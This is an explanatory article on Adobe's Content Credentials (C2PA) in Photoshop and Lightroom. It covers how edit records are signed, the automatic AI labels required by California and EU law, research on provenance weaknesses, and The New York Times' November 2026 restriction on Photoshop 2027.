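# Content Credentials in Adobe Photoshop and Lightroom

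## What Content Credentials are and when Adobe introduced them

Content Credentials are digitally signed records of a file's origin and later changes. Adobe Photoshop and Lightroom can attach them to a picture when a user exports it. The record may include the maker's name, the edits made and any use of generative AI. Its format is an open standard that some camera makers and other software companies also use.

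Photographs carried descriptive data long before Content Credentials. A camera writes the time, the exposure settings and often the location into a part of the file called Exif. Picture desks add captions and credit lines in fields defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). Neither kind of data has any protection of its own, so anyone with a free metadata editor can change the name in the credit line or move the date back a year without leaving a trace in the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes the Content Credentials standard, wrote it to solve this problem. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, people who wanted to describe their work had no way to do so that was secure, standardized across platforms and "tamper-evident". A tamper-evident record can still be altered, but the alteration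 shows.

### The parts of a record

A photographer might take a picture of a flooded street, crop and brighten it, and export it from Photoshop as a JPEG with a Content Credentials record attached.

Each statement in that record, such as "cropped" or the photographer's name, is called an assertion. C2PA defines a set of standard assertions and lets other organizations add their own. Software can also copy the old Exif and IPTC fields into an assertion, which gives those fields the same protection as the rest of the record.

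A content hash, a short code that software computes from the file's data, ties the record to this specific picture. SHA2-256, a common method that C2PA uses, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. If someone later paints a car out of the flooded street, the edited file will produce a different code. The code will also change if a website recompresses the picture to save space. A mismatch therefore shows that the data covered by the hash has changed, but not whether the change was a forgery or a harmless re-save.

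A hash alone would protect little, since a forger could alter the picture and compute a new hash. The exporting software therefore gathers the assertions into a list, which C2PA calls a claim, and signs it digitally with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Nobody can produce a valid signature without that key, but anyone can check one with the matching public key. If a thief puts a new name in the flood picture's record, the changed assertion no longer matches the signed claim, and the thief cannot sign the claim again as the original signer.

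The thief could still sign it with a different key, so the signature comes with a certificate, a document in which a recognized authority vouches for the holder of a key. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, which also secure websites and signed PDF files. For example, before the authority issued a certificate for C2PA's own website, c2pa.org, it verified that the applicant controlled that domain. For Content Credentials, C2PA keeps a list of authorities that issue certificates to makers of hardware and software. If the thief signs the flood picture with a homemade certificate, a checking program will find that the record is intact but that the signer's certificate doesn't come from a listed authority.

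The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, the signed block of data that Photoshop writes into the JPEG. "Content Credential" is C2PA's preferred everyday name for a manifest, and the plural is also the name of the whole technology.

An edited picture is usually made from an earlier one, which its manifest lists as an ingredient. In an example from C2PA, a newspaper's media desk opens a photograph from a camera that writes manifests, crops it and darkens the corners. The new manifest records both edits and identifies the original photograph as the parent. If the original had a manifest, the new file includes that too, so a composite picture can carry manifests for its source images and for the images those were made from. C2PA acknowledges a weakness in this system. The new file does not normally include the original's pixels, so recipients cannot recompute the original's hash.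 They have to rely on the editing software to check the ingredient when the user adds it and record the result.

Under C2PA, a successful check establishes that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, that it belongs to this file and that the signer is on a known trust list. It does not establish that the picture is truthful, since a photographer could flood a street with a fire hose and still produce a picture with a flawless record.

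### Two organizations and one feature

That JPEG involves three things with overlapping names. The oldest is the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI), which Adobe, Twitter and The New York Times founded in 2019, according to PetaPixel's *Photoshop's 'Content Credentials' Embeds Attribution Data into Photos* (2021). The CAI is an Adobe-led membership group that promotes the use of provenance records but does not write the standard. It had more than 350 members in October 2021. Adobe's *5–Year anniversary of the Content Authenticity Initiative* (2024) reports more than 3,700 three years later. Those figures measure interest in the idea but don't show how many pictures carry a record.

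Adobe co-founded C2PA, the standards body, in 2021. The CAI helped set it up under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open technology projects, as Photofocus reported at the time. C2PA released version 1.0 of its specification on January 26, 2022 (C2PA, 2022). Version 2.3, released in December 2025, extended the standard to live video streams and plain text files.

In Photoshop and Lightroom, "Content Credentials" is an option that users can switch on to add identity and edit history, creating the optional credential. Since August 2026, the apps have also attached the automatic AI label, a record of AI use that users cannot switch off. Both are C2PA manifests. Adobe co-founded the body that writes the C2PA standard, leads the group that promotes it and sells software that implements it, which is a reason to read its accounts of progress as those of an interested party.

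### From the Photoshop beta to the automatic labels

Adobe announced Content Credentials for Photoshop in October 2021 and released the feature as a beta. PetaPixel's report presented it as part of the CAI's effort against image disinformation. Crediting creators was also part of the feature from the beginning. *What is Content Credentials (Beta)?*, a help page on Adobe's portfolio site Behance, describes attribution and history data that creators can attach on export.

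A third purpose was to help collectors check that an NFT came from the picture's creator. In 2021 artists were selling NFTs, blockchain tokens that buyers treat as proof of owning a digital work, but thieves could mint tokens for pictures they had not made. Photoshop let users link a crypto wallet to their credentials. SlashGear reported that Adobe had arranged for four marketplaces (KnownOrigin, OpenSea, Rarible and SuperRare) to display the records, so that a collector could compare the wallet in a picture's record with the one that had minted the token. In the same announcement, Adobe introduced a public website for reading a picture's record.

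Adobe released the 2021 beta before the standard was finished. The first Photoshop version to follow the completed standard came out in April 2022. Adobe called it the first major implementation of C2PA 1.0 in a guide for NFT artists that also mentioned restoring trust online. That October, Parsons (2022), the CAI's senior director, used photojournalists as the leading example instead in *Adobe MAX 2022*, a report on Adobe's yearly conference. The report also announced partnerships with Leica and Nikon to build provenance records into cameras.

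In 2023 Adobe began automatically attaching Content Credentials to images generated by Firefly, its family of generative AI models. This was the first part of the program that added credentials without the image's creator choosing them. Photoshop's existing Content Credentials feature remained optional.

Adobe introduced Content Credentials in desktop Lightroom in April 2023, as a "Technology Preview" in version 6.3, according to its release notes, *Feature summary for Lightroom (April 2023 release)* (2023). Nikitas (2023), in *Adobe Lightroom Updates*, reported the preview for desktop Lightroom and Camera Raw, Adobe's tool for developing unprocessed camera files, but not for the mobile apps or Lightroom Classic, the separate desktop version. *Adobe Content Credentials check-in* (2024) gives a later date. It has Adobe beginning to roll out support in Camera Raw, Lightroom and Photoshop "earlier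 this year", which is more than two years late for Photoshop.

The next stage, which Adobe called Early Access, began in May 2024 with Camera Raw 16.3. Adobe's *Lightroom feature summary (May 2024 release)* (2024) does not list the feature. On August 22, Flohr (2024), an Adobe community manager, announced Early Access for the whole Lightroom family in a forum thread, with the option off by default. Adobe's *Lightroom Feature Summary (October 2024 release)* (2024) lists the feature for the desktop, iOS, Android and web versions, and its *Lightroom Classic feature summary (October 2024 release)* (2024) lists it for Classic. Desktop Lightroom had trial support from April 2023, and the rest of the family followed in the second half of 2024.

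The announcement in Flohr's thread mentioned trust and transparency "in the age of AI", a phrase with no equivalent in the 2023 Lightroom notes. At its conference that October, Adobe described Content Credentials as a "nutrition label" for digital content and announced a separate web app, Adobe Content Authenticity, which opened as a private beta, followed by a public beta in 2025. The app is free and, as Digital Camera World's *If you don't tick this box in Photoshop, you're a fool* (2025) noted, it also signs work from non-Adobe software. The case for the app was largely about artists, and an Adobe representative told Creative Bloq at the launch, "This is a tool that our creators have asked for."

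Adobe introduced automatic AI labels in August 2026. Its *Generative AI content transparency* describes a gradual rollout through that month across its creative, document and marketing software. Adobe did not add labels to files that users had made with generative tools before the rollout, but files from Firefly's web app and other apps that already attached a label kept it. Adobe introduced the automatic labels for legal reasons. It cites the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, under which companies that offer generative tools must mark whatever those tools create or change with lasting information that software can read.

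By then, Adobe stated different aims for the two kinds of record. It presents the automatic label as disclosure required by law and the optional credential mainly as a way for creators to get credit. Adobe's Lightroom help page, updated on August 25, 2026, promises attribution and "greater transparency" and mentions neither misinformation nor NFTs. The identity details it offers are a verified name and social media accounts, with no crypto wallet. Transparency has been an aim at every stage, but its focus has changed. In 2021 the concern was deceptive pictures from any source, and photographers could respond by volunteering a picture's history. The 2026 labels more narrowly disclose whether someone used a generative tool, even if the user doesn't want to share that information.

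Five years after the first release, parts of the system are still in beta. Photoshop users open the optional feature through a panel that Adobe still called "Content Credentials (Beta)" in October 2026. Adobe's Photoshop release notes, which run to version 28.0 of November 2026, list fixes to the feature but don't announce that it has left beta. The web app and the Inspect tool, Adobe's page for reading the record of an uploaded file, are also in beta. Adobe's *Explore the Content Credentials ecosystem* labeled both as betas in March 2026, and Adobe's help menu still did in late November. The feature is further along in Lightroom and Camera Raw. The Camera Raw help page had the words "Early Access" in April 2025, but Adobe had removed them by August 25, 2026, and the Lightroom page of that date doesn't have them either. Adobe switched on the automatic AI label by default, without an optional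 trial stage.

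## Exporting an edited photograph: what is recorded and what the signature proves

The photographer from the earlier example prepares the flooded-street picture for publication. The camera, such as a Leica M11-P, writes its own C2PA record. In Photoshop, the photographer crops the frame, warms the colors and replaces the flat gray sky with a stormier one from another photograph, all without generative tools. They then export the result as a JPEG with the optional credential.

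### Recording the edits in Photoshop

The photographer has to turn the feature on before editing, because Photoshop builds the edit history while the user works and can't reliably tell from the finished pixels that someone cropped a picture or warmed its colors. Adobe offers a setting that turns recording on for every new document, so that the history runs "from start to finish". Users can also turn it on for a single picture in the Content Credentials (Beta) panel. If recording stops partway through or runs into a problem, the finished record will include a note that some edits may be missing, according to Adobe's Lightroom help page, but viewers won't be able to tell what those edits were.

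The first entry in the history records the opening of the camera photograph, which becomes the parent ingredient. A manifest can have only one parent, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing ingredients*. The new file also contains the camera's own record.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the inspect tool on Adobe Content Authenticity (Beta)* reproduces part of a manifest from Adobe software. Its entry for a crop has the code "c2pa.cropped" and the description "Used cropping tools, reducing or expanding visible content area", but doesn't give the crop's size or position in the frame. Adobe describes the history as a general list of edit types, such as color, exposure, cropping and orientation, so a slight warming and a change from midday to dusk could both appear as a color adjustment.

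When the photographer places the stormy sky on a new layer, Photoshop logs the step and lists the sky picture as a second ingredient, labeled a "component". The record includes small previews of the ingredients, so viewers can see where the sky came from and roughly what the crop removed. If the photographer cropped out a bystander, that person may still be visible in the preview of the original.

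The sky picture may also come with its own C2PA record. The composite's record can be valid even if the sky picture's record is invalid.

To finish, the photographer selects File > Export > Export As. In December 2025, Adobe listed JPG and PNG as the only formats that supported Content Credentials in this dialog. The photographer can attach the record to the file, publish it to Adobe's Content Credentials cloud or leave it out. Adobe's *Secure your image's attribution and history data with Content Credentials* describes further choices in the panel, where users decide whether to share their name, connected accounts and edits, and can preview the result. If the photographer includes everything, the record might look like this:

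```
ILLUSTRATION: a simplified, invented manifest

Title:          flooded-street.jpg
App used:       Adobe Photoshop
Name:           Dana Reyes
Accounts:       Instagram, Behance
Actions:        1. Opened a pre-existing file
                2. Cropped
                3. Adjusted color
                4. Placed another image
Ingredients:    street-original.jpg  (parent, has its own record)
                storm-sky.jpg        (component, no record)
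File hash:      SHA2-256, 7f3a...c91e
Signed by:      Adobe Inc.
Signing time:   October 12, 2026, 14:05 UTC
```

### The hash, the signature and the Inspect tool

The exporting software hashes the picture file and the statements in the record, which are called assertions. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Manifest examples* includes the full record of a small test JPEG. That record has four assertions: a preview image, the author's name, a list of actions and the hash of the file. The record's claim contains a separate hash for each assertion.

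The file hash in this example covers the whole JPEG except the 51,179-byte block that holds the manifest. The software has to leave this block out because writing the hash into the manifest would change the data it had just hashed. The signature protects the manifest instead. The preview image takes up more than half of the block, which helps explain why attaching a record makes a file larger.

Adobe, not the photographer, signs the claim, using its own certificate. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's extract, the issuer is "Adobe Inc." and the certificate is named "Adobe C2PA". The photographer's name is only one of the statements in the record. By signing, Adobe therefore vouches for what its software recorded, and it advises viewers to trust the information as much as they would the app or device that recorded it.

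The standard strongly recommends adding a timestamp from an independent service, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Working with manifests* compares to a notary. The timestamp is evidence that the signature existed on a certain date. Without one, the record stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires.

A picture editor who receives the JPEG can open it in the Inspect tool. The left panel shows a preview and, under "Recorded by", the signer's name. In the middle, the camera photograph and the sky picture appear as branches of a tree, and the editor can compare images side by side or with a slider. The right panel lists the signing date, the photographer's linked accounts, the app, the edits and the ingredients. A small "cr" icon marks any ingredient that has its own record. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, Inspect displays "Unrecognized" if the signer's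 certificate isn't on C2PA's trust list.

In this case, the editor would learn that the sky came from another photograph, which might be reason enough to reject the picture for news use.

### The same export from Lightroom

In Lightroom, users choose whether to attach Content Credentials when they export a photograph. The option is off by default, according to Desai, an Adobe product manager for Lightroom, on the company's forum, and users can turn it on for one export or for all of them. Lightroom leaves the original photograph untouched and stores edits as a list of settings, which is still available when the user exports a copy. The procedure is less clear for Lightroom Classic. Adobe's help page describes applying the credential at export but also tells users to turn the feature on for each document. The page also says the feature needs an internet connection.

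Lightroom users can include their name (under the label "Producer"), their connected accounts and their "edits and activity", in any combination. They can also apply the same settings to many photographs in one export. An earlier version of Adobe's Lightroom page listed support only for JPEG files. By August 25, 2026, Adobe listed support for every format except PSD and PSB, Photoshop's layered formats.

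Many photographers adjust a picture in Lightroom and then send it to Photoshop with the "Edit in Photoshop" command. Content Credentials doesn't support that route, so photographers who use it will lose part of the edit history. To keep the history, they have to export the picture from Lightroom with a credential, open the exported file in Photoshop, turn on recording before making changes and export it again. If they want to return to Lightroom, they must import the second exported file.

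### Names, accounts and the request not to train AI

Adobe's *Manage Preferences*, a help page from March 2026, describes two ways to add a name in the company's Content Authenticity web app. Users can import a verified name from LinkedIn, which requires a government ID or other documentation. The displayed name can differ from the legal name on those documents if the legal name is visible on the user's LinkedIn profile. Users can instead add the name on their Adobe account, and viewers can see that the user entered it without verification. Users link a social media account by logging in to it.

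A login is good evidence that the user controls an account, and a LinkedIn check is good evidence of who the user is, but neither establishes who took the photograph. Someone could attach a verified name to a stolen picture. Adobe's *Customization of Content Credentials* gives an email address for people who find that someone else has applied credentials to their work.

Photoshop and Lightroom have their own identity settings, and in March 2026 neither app offered the verified name. Adobe's August 2026 Lightroom page lists a verified name among the details a record can include, but its instructions mention only the "Producer" option. The page doesn't explain whether that name now comes from LinkedIn. A picture editor should therefore put more weight on the linked accounts in a Photoshop record than on the name.

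The web app also lets creators add a request that generative AI models not train on or use their work. Creators must include a verified name or at least one social media account to select this option. Photoshop and Lightroom did not offer this option in March 2026, so the photographer would need to add the request to the exported JPEG in the web app.

According to Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference*, creators can't upload a picture to Adobe Stock, Adobe's marketplace for stock images, if the picture's record includes the request. Adobe trains Firefly on licensed pictures, including those in Adobe Stock. The request also blocks the picture from Firefly tools that use an uploaded image as a guide to style or structure, even though those tools don't train on it.

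Few companies outside Adobe support the request. In September 2025 Adobe named only Firefly and Spawning, a company that helps artists opt out of AI training, as supporting it. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview* listed the same two in August 2026. Other AI developers can ignore the request, yet a photographer who makes it gives up sales on Adobe Stock.

### The fault with Pixel 10 photographs

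For nearly a year, the apps mishandled some photographs that already had a record from the camera. On September 9, 2025, a user of Adobe's forum posted a picture from Google's Pixel 10, a phone that attaches C2PA records to its photographs. Several programs that check these records accepted the original file, but Lightroom Classic would not export it with a credential and displayed "Couldn't apply Content Credentials".

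Photoshop exported the picture with a credential, but the record was faulty. The user found that c2patool, a command-line program for developers, accepted the file, while online validators, which check C2PA records, rejected it. A photographer who tested the export with only c2patool could have published a picture whose record failed elsewhere.

Flohr, the Adobe community manager, replied the same day that the company was investigating. On August 4, 2026, almost eleven months later, Flohr announced that the August release of Adobe's photography apps included an update for the problem, but didn't explain the cause. The fault undermined one of the main uses of Content Credentials, because a camera record followed by an editing record gives viewers the most complete history of a photograph.

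### What the signature proves

Even when it works correctly, Photoshop can record only what happens in Photoshop. If the stormy sky came from an AI image generator and arrived without a record of its origin, the photographer's manifest would list it as an ordinary component. The history would be accurate but incomplete, and viewers would not learn from it that the sky was AI-generated.

In March 2026, Nemecek, He and colleagues tested a version of this problem in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. They generated 500 images with AI and added an invisible watermark, a signal in the pixels that identified each image as synthetic. They then gave the images C2PA records that mentioned only ordinary editing. The records passed the signature check, and a separate detector found the watermarks. Both checks worked as intended, but the records and the watermarks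 contradicted each other. The researchers did not have to break any cryptography, because C2PA did not require a signer to declare that an image came from AI.

Nemecek and colleagues propose that software compare the two results. Their combined check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including images they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. This is a strong result, but the conditions were favorable because they knew which watermark to look for. The check can't work if a generator adds no watermark, and a survey they cite found that only 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking. They also signed the records with a certificate they made themselves, so the Inspect tool would have marked the signer as "Unrecognized". Their experiment shows a gap in the standard, but they did not test whether a company on the trust list would sign such a record.

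According to C2PA, a valid record confirms what a signer stated but not whether the statement is true. In a September paper, C2PA (2025) adds that the system is "not a cure-all for misinformation" and should work alongside fact-checking and the detection of fakes. This is a fair answer to the contradictory records, as long as websites and advertisements don't present a credential as proof that a picture is real.

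It is a weaker answer to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026), which tested whether C2PA meets its narrower claims. The team was mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one member from the US National Security Agency. They found only two security claims in the C2PA specifications: that approved validators can detect tampering with the record, and that they can detect changes to the file, apart from any bytes in an "exclusion range" that the hash does not cover.

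The block that holds the manifest must be in the exclusion range, but the standard lets software exclude other data as well. C2PA allowed this partly for privacy, so that a photographer could remove a location from a picture without invalidating the manifest. On Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the excluded data included the GPS location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one photograph, and an approved validator displayed the false location without a warning. This conflicts with C2PA's statement in its 2025 paper that "any changes to the asset will invalidate the Manifest". The test involved a phone, so it does not establish that Photoshop leaves location data unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest additional signatures to allow such removals while protecting the whole file.

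They also argue that a trustworthy system needs three guarantees that C2PA does not claim to provide:

- The device or app that makes a record and the program that checks it should agree on the time of signing.
- Approved validators should reach the same verdict on the same file, provided that they use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists.
- Validators should detect a change to any part of the file, including data outside the C2PA record.

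In their tests, C2PA met neither its own two claims nor these three goals. The signature did not cover the timestamp, so someone could replace the date without validators detecting the change. An editor should therefore be more cautious about the signing date in a record than about its list of edits.

The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image as if it were a camera photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, after which validators should not have trusted it. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the image's signature as valid, while another approved validator showed it as invalid. Neither displayed the revocation. C2PA had made revocation checks optional because of privacy concerns, since an online check can reveal which files someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that validators could instead download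 lists of revoked certificates, which they consider more private but C2PA forbids.

Genuine records can also fail validation. An image from a pilot program run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed a check in January 2025 but failed a year later in Inspect and another validator, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA's 2025 paper describes adding a trusted timestamp as a remedy, but someone must do this before the certificate expires.

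C2PA says its conformance program assures that products create and check records correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the program relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine source code or set security requirements for validators. They recommend independent audits and mandatory revocation checks, and they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until it improves. In their full technical study, they note that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporate some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, which C2PA released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

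## Using a generative tool: the automatic AI label and The New York Times' restriction

Before exporting the flooded-street picture, the photographer uses Photoshop's Remove tool to paint over a plastic bottle floating near the curb. The tool fills the gap with new water, and a menu in the options bar controls whether it uses Adobe's Firefly models to do so. D Fosse, whom Adobe's forum lists as a "Community Expert", pointed out the menu in a reply to LiquidFractal's *Will Content Credentials ever be optional?* (2026) and added that Photoshop saves the setting. A photographer who allowed generative AI months ago could therefore use it again without noticing.

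### What triggers the label and what it contains

According to Adobe's *Generative AI content labeling FAQ*, since August 2026 the app has attached C2PA metadata to a file in the background when someone uses a "qualifying" generative tool to create or modify content. What Adobe calls traditional AI-powered features don't trigger this. The FAQ doesn't list the qualifying tools, but forum users report that the Remove tool triggers a label when it uses Firefly.

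For the picture without the bottle, the label might look like this:

```
ILLUSTRATION: a simplified, invented automatic AI label

App used:        Adobe Photoshop
AI model:        Adobe Firefly
Type of use:     Modified using generative AI
Date and time:   November 12, 2026, 10:32 UTC
Identifier:      4e1b...90d7
```

Adobe says a label may include these five kinds of detail. None describes what the tool changed or how much of the picture it affected. If the photographer had used Firefly to add a boat full of stranded people, the label could contain the same entries, except for the time and identifier.

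The label still applies when a user chooses another company's model inside an Adobe app. According to Adobe's page on its marketing software, the rule covers supported third-party models, and the identifier distinguishes each use of generative AI.

Adobe doesn't add a visible mark to the picture, so viewers have to open the file in the Inspect tool or similar software to find the label. Adobe's *Watermarks for Generative AI content FAQ* (August 18, 2026) directs users to instructions for adding their own mark and leaves them to work out whether a law or a website's policy requires one.

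The label and the optional credential differ in who decides to attach them:

| | Automatic AI label | Optional credential |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Using a qualifying generative tool | Turning on Content Credentials |
| What it may contain | App, AI model, whether AI generated or modified the content, time, identifier | Name, linked accounts, edits, ingredients |
| Can the user leave it out? | No | Yes |

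The overlapping names cause confusion because turning off "Content Credentials" stops only the optional record. One Lightroom user turned the feature off, edited photographs with Generative Remove and found AI labels on the exported files. A forum moderator replied that this was intentional and suggested the non-generative Heal tool for minor retouching, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), a digest of press reports and Adobe documents.

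### The laws behind the label

Adobe's FAQ states that users can't disable the metadata "under the new laws", naming the California AI Transparency Act and the EU AI Act.

The California law covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users. Lawmakers postponed its effective date from January 2026 to August 2, which helps explain the timing of Adobe's rollout. Covered companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. The disclosure must include the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Much of Adobe's list therefore follows the statute. The companies must also provide a free tool for detecting their own systems' output.

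The same law requires the disclosure to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. Metadata alone falls far short of this standard. In April 2026 ThioJoe, another of the forum's experts, told LiquidFractal that a PNG editing program seemed able to delete the record from an exported file. The signature on a C2PA record exposes changes to the record but can't prevent someone from deleting it entirely.

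Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. Under the same article, people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, so a news photographer who added a convincing boat full of people to a photo couldn't rely on Adobe's hidden label alone.

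The EU duty doesn't apply to AI that performs "an assistive function for standard editing" or that doesn't substantially alter the material the user supplied. Removing a bottle from a flood scene could plausibly be exempt, but adding the boat could not. California's law has no equivalent exemption. Its main exemption is for services that offer only games, television, films and similar material that users did not make.

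Adobe's FAQ doesn't describe different rules for different places. A single worldwide rule is simpler to run, and California's penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, gives Adobe a reason to label too much rather than too little. Legal requirements are therefore a good explanation for why users can't turn the label off, but a weaker one for why Adobe labels every small repair in Europe, where the law allows more discretion.

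### Forced and mistaken labels before August 2026

Users were complaining about compulsory labels almost three years before these laws took effect. *Forced Content Credentials on my Art* (2023) describes a user's attempt in September 2023 to export a picture from Photoshop 25 with Content Credentials turned off. Photoshop displayed a message that it would attach a credential anyway because the picture contained AI-generated elements. The user denied this and worried that the client would see the label and refuse to pay.

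When users turned on the Content Credentials beta in Photoshop, the app automatically ticked a box called "Generative AI Transparency", according to Trusted Reviews' *How to add Content Credentials to an image in Photoshop*. In 2025 Adobe still called credentials "generally optional" but said it applied them automatically to some generated content.

Results varied in practice. In March 2026, ThioJoe used Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that creates image content from a written prompt, and exported the result as a PNG with Content Credentials turned off. ThioJoe found no credential in the file, even after searching its internal data. A month later, ThioJoe did encounter a forced credential but couldn't work out what had caused it.

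On June 17, the user ahweber reported in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports, regardless of AI usage* (2026) that every export now carried a credential naming Firefly, even when the feature was off and the image had been made without AI. Johan Elzenga, another forum expert, tried to reproduce the problem in Photoshop 27.8 by removing something with a generative tool. Photoshop displayed a prompt about Content Credentials on export, but Elzenga could decline them.

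These user reports don't establish how often Photoshop attached a label or why, but they suggest that its behavior was inconsistent even among recent versions. Adobe's August rule at least gave users one answer about whether they could decline.

Some labels that seem mistaken may be accurate. A user might not know that the Remove tool was set to use Firefly. A label can also come from somebody else's file. LiquidFractal, who refuses to use Firefly for ethical reasons, got an "AI-generated" label on artwork built from a mockup, a ready-made template that designers put their own pictures into. Another forum member asked whether LiquidFractal was sure where the files in the mockup came from. Nobody answered in the thread, but C2PA records are meant to carry this kind of history from one file to the next. In *Adobe's AI gaslighting*, a thread on a site for 3D artists, a user found an unexpected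 label on just one picture in a series and couldn't remember doing anything different to it.

A more fundamental complaint was that the label stayed after the AI content was removed. ThioJoe deleted every layer of a document, added a blank white one and still got the credential. D Fosse explained to ahweber that Content Credentials records only that someone used the tool, not what happens to the result. ahweber objected that if someone takes a ball out of a box, it is inaccurate to say the box contains a ball.

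Both descriptions of the problem are reasonable. It is true that someone used Firefly in the document containing the blank white page, but "modified using generative AI" is misleading as a description of the finished picture. One practical reason to keep the label is that a user could copy generated pixels onto another layer and delete the original, and Photoshop would have to track those pixels through every later edit to know whether any remained. But a photographer who tries the Remove tool, dislikes the result and undoes it would have good reason to feel wronged by a permanent label. The tests predate the August rollout, so Photoshop 2027 may treat deleted content differently.

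### The New York Times' restriction

In November 2026, The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers telling them not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. The restriction covers version 28.0.0, which Adobe released that month, and all later updates. On November 24, *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers* (Deck, 2026) linked to a social media post about the email. Editor and Publisher's *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns* noted that a Times spokesperson had confirmed the restriction to The Verge.

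The New York Times' email warned that photographers might not notice when features in the new version of Photoshop rely on AI, and that using them could leave metadata labeling a picture "as AI-generated". Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the warning, along with The Verge's explanation of the paper's concern. In 2025 the Times said it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs but may make minimal color adjustments so that they reproduce accurately. An AI label on one of its pictures could reduce readers' trust in the paper, even if the edit was trivial.

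Under that policy, the photographer in the flooded street couldn't remove the bottle, with or without AI. But a photographer who follows the policy might still end up with an AI label on a photo after using a tool that seems harmless. The Verge suggested that this could happen with older features such as automated selection, which picks out a person or a sky so that the user can adjust it separately. It reported that such tools "may now be considered part of the AI suite".

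This is hard to reconcile with Adobe's FAQ, which excludes traditional AI features. If the FAQ is accurate, selecting the sky and darkening it shouldn't produce a label. The Verge's November 24 report didn't identify the features that worried the Times, and Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions by publication.

The only report of a test is in Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI That The New York Times Told Photographers* (2026), which says the website DIY Photography confirmed that basic blemish retouching in Photoshop 2027 produces an AI label. The post is weak evidence because an AI model wrote it and it doesn't name the tool that DIY Photography used. A label would be unsurprising if the tool was the Remove tool with Firefly allowed, but would contradict Adobe's FAQ if the tool was one of the older healing brushes.

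The names of the new features don't always show whether using them will add an AI label. Version 28.0 includes Generative restyle, which lets users adjust an AI edit with sliders, and few people would be surprised to get a label for using it. It also includes Relight, which adds up to three light sources to a picture, according to Adobe. A photographer can't tell from that name whether brightening a face with it will add a label. D Fosse had offered a rule of thumb that all of Adobe's generative AI runs on the company's servers, but this may be less useful now because the Remove tool in version 28.0 can run offline on some Windows computers, according to Adobe's release notes.

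The photographer Marco Secchi (2026) wrote in *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* that a picture editor ought to be able to ask what a photographer changed and "get a straight answer", but that this is difficult when the software has made a decision the photographer didn't know about. This concern would remain even if Adobe removed every label, because a photographer who unknowingly replaces real water with generated water has broken the Times' policy whether or not the file contains a record of it.

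The restriction only partly keeps labels out of the Times' files. Since the August rollout, generative tools in Photoshop 2026 may also produce them, and Lightroom's Generative Remove does. Avoiding generative tools in every version would address the cause more directly, but the Times would have to tell photographers which tools to avoid, and Adobe hasn't published a list. A rule based on a version number is much easier to follow and check.

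Freelancers who want to comply have to be careful when updating Photoshop, because Adobe's Creative Cloud app removes the old version by default when it installs a new one. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* explains that users must deselect "Remove older versions" in the update settings to keep both. Those who have already updated can reinstall Photoshop 2026 through the Creative Cloud app.

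### Whether the label should be compulsory

If users could decline the AI label, those with something to hide would do so, and viewers would learn nothing from its absence. D Fosse told LiquidFractal that "if it was optional, the whole point would be gone". This is a strong argument against letting users turn the label off, but making it compulsory in Adobe's apps only partly solves the problem, because a determined deceiver can delete the metadata or use a generator that doesn't add any. The people most likely to keep the label are those who weren't trying to deceive anyone, such as a photographer who removed a bottle from a photo.

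That makes the label's lack of detail more serious. It can distinguish pictures that AI generated from those it modified, but "modified" covers both the removed bottle and the invented boat. A photographer can add context by turning on the optional credential before editing. An editor could then compare the result with the credential's preview of the original photograph and see that only a bottle had been removed. But this leaves the photographer to explain the edit, and it helps only viewers who look beyond the words "generative AI". Adobe could reduce the problem without adding an off switch by recording which tool the user chose and roughly how much of the picture it changed.

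The uncertainty about which tools count is harder to defend, because Adobe could make disclosure compulsory and still tell users what triggers it. ahweber complained that Photoshop gave no reason for the credential on export and no way to fix the cause, and asked, "What are all the tools, where are they?" A published list and a warning before the first generative edit would resolve most of these complaints. Photographers would know beforehand when an edit would add the credential, and viewers would still get the same information.

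Many critics want a switch that turns off the generative tools themselves. On November 26, Foley (2026) asked in *After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe to recover trust* whether Adobe would "give us the switch". Such a switch would be compatible with both laws, since a photographer who can't use generative AI has nothing to disclose. It would also let newspapers give photographers a simpler instruction than to avoid a whole version of Photoshop. At present, users have to find the setting in each tool. D Fosse has done so and reports that avoiding generative AI is "not difficult", but would still prefer one switch in Preferences.

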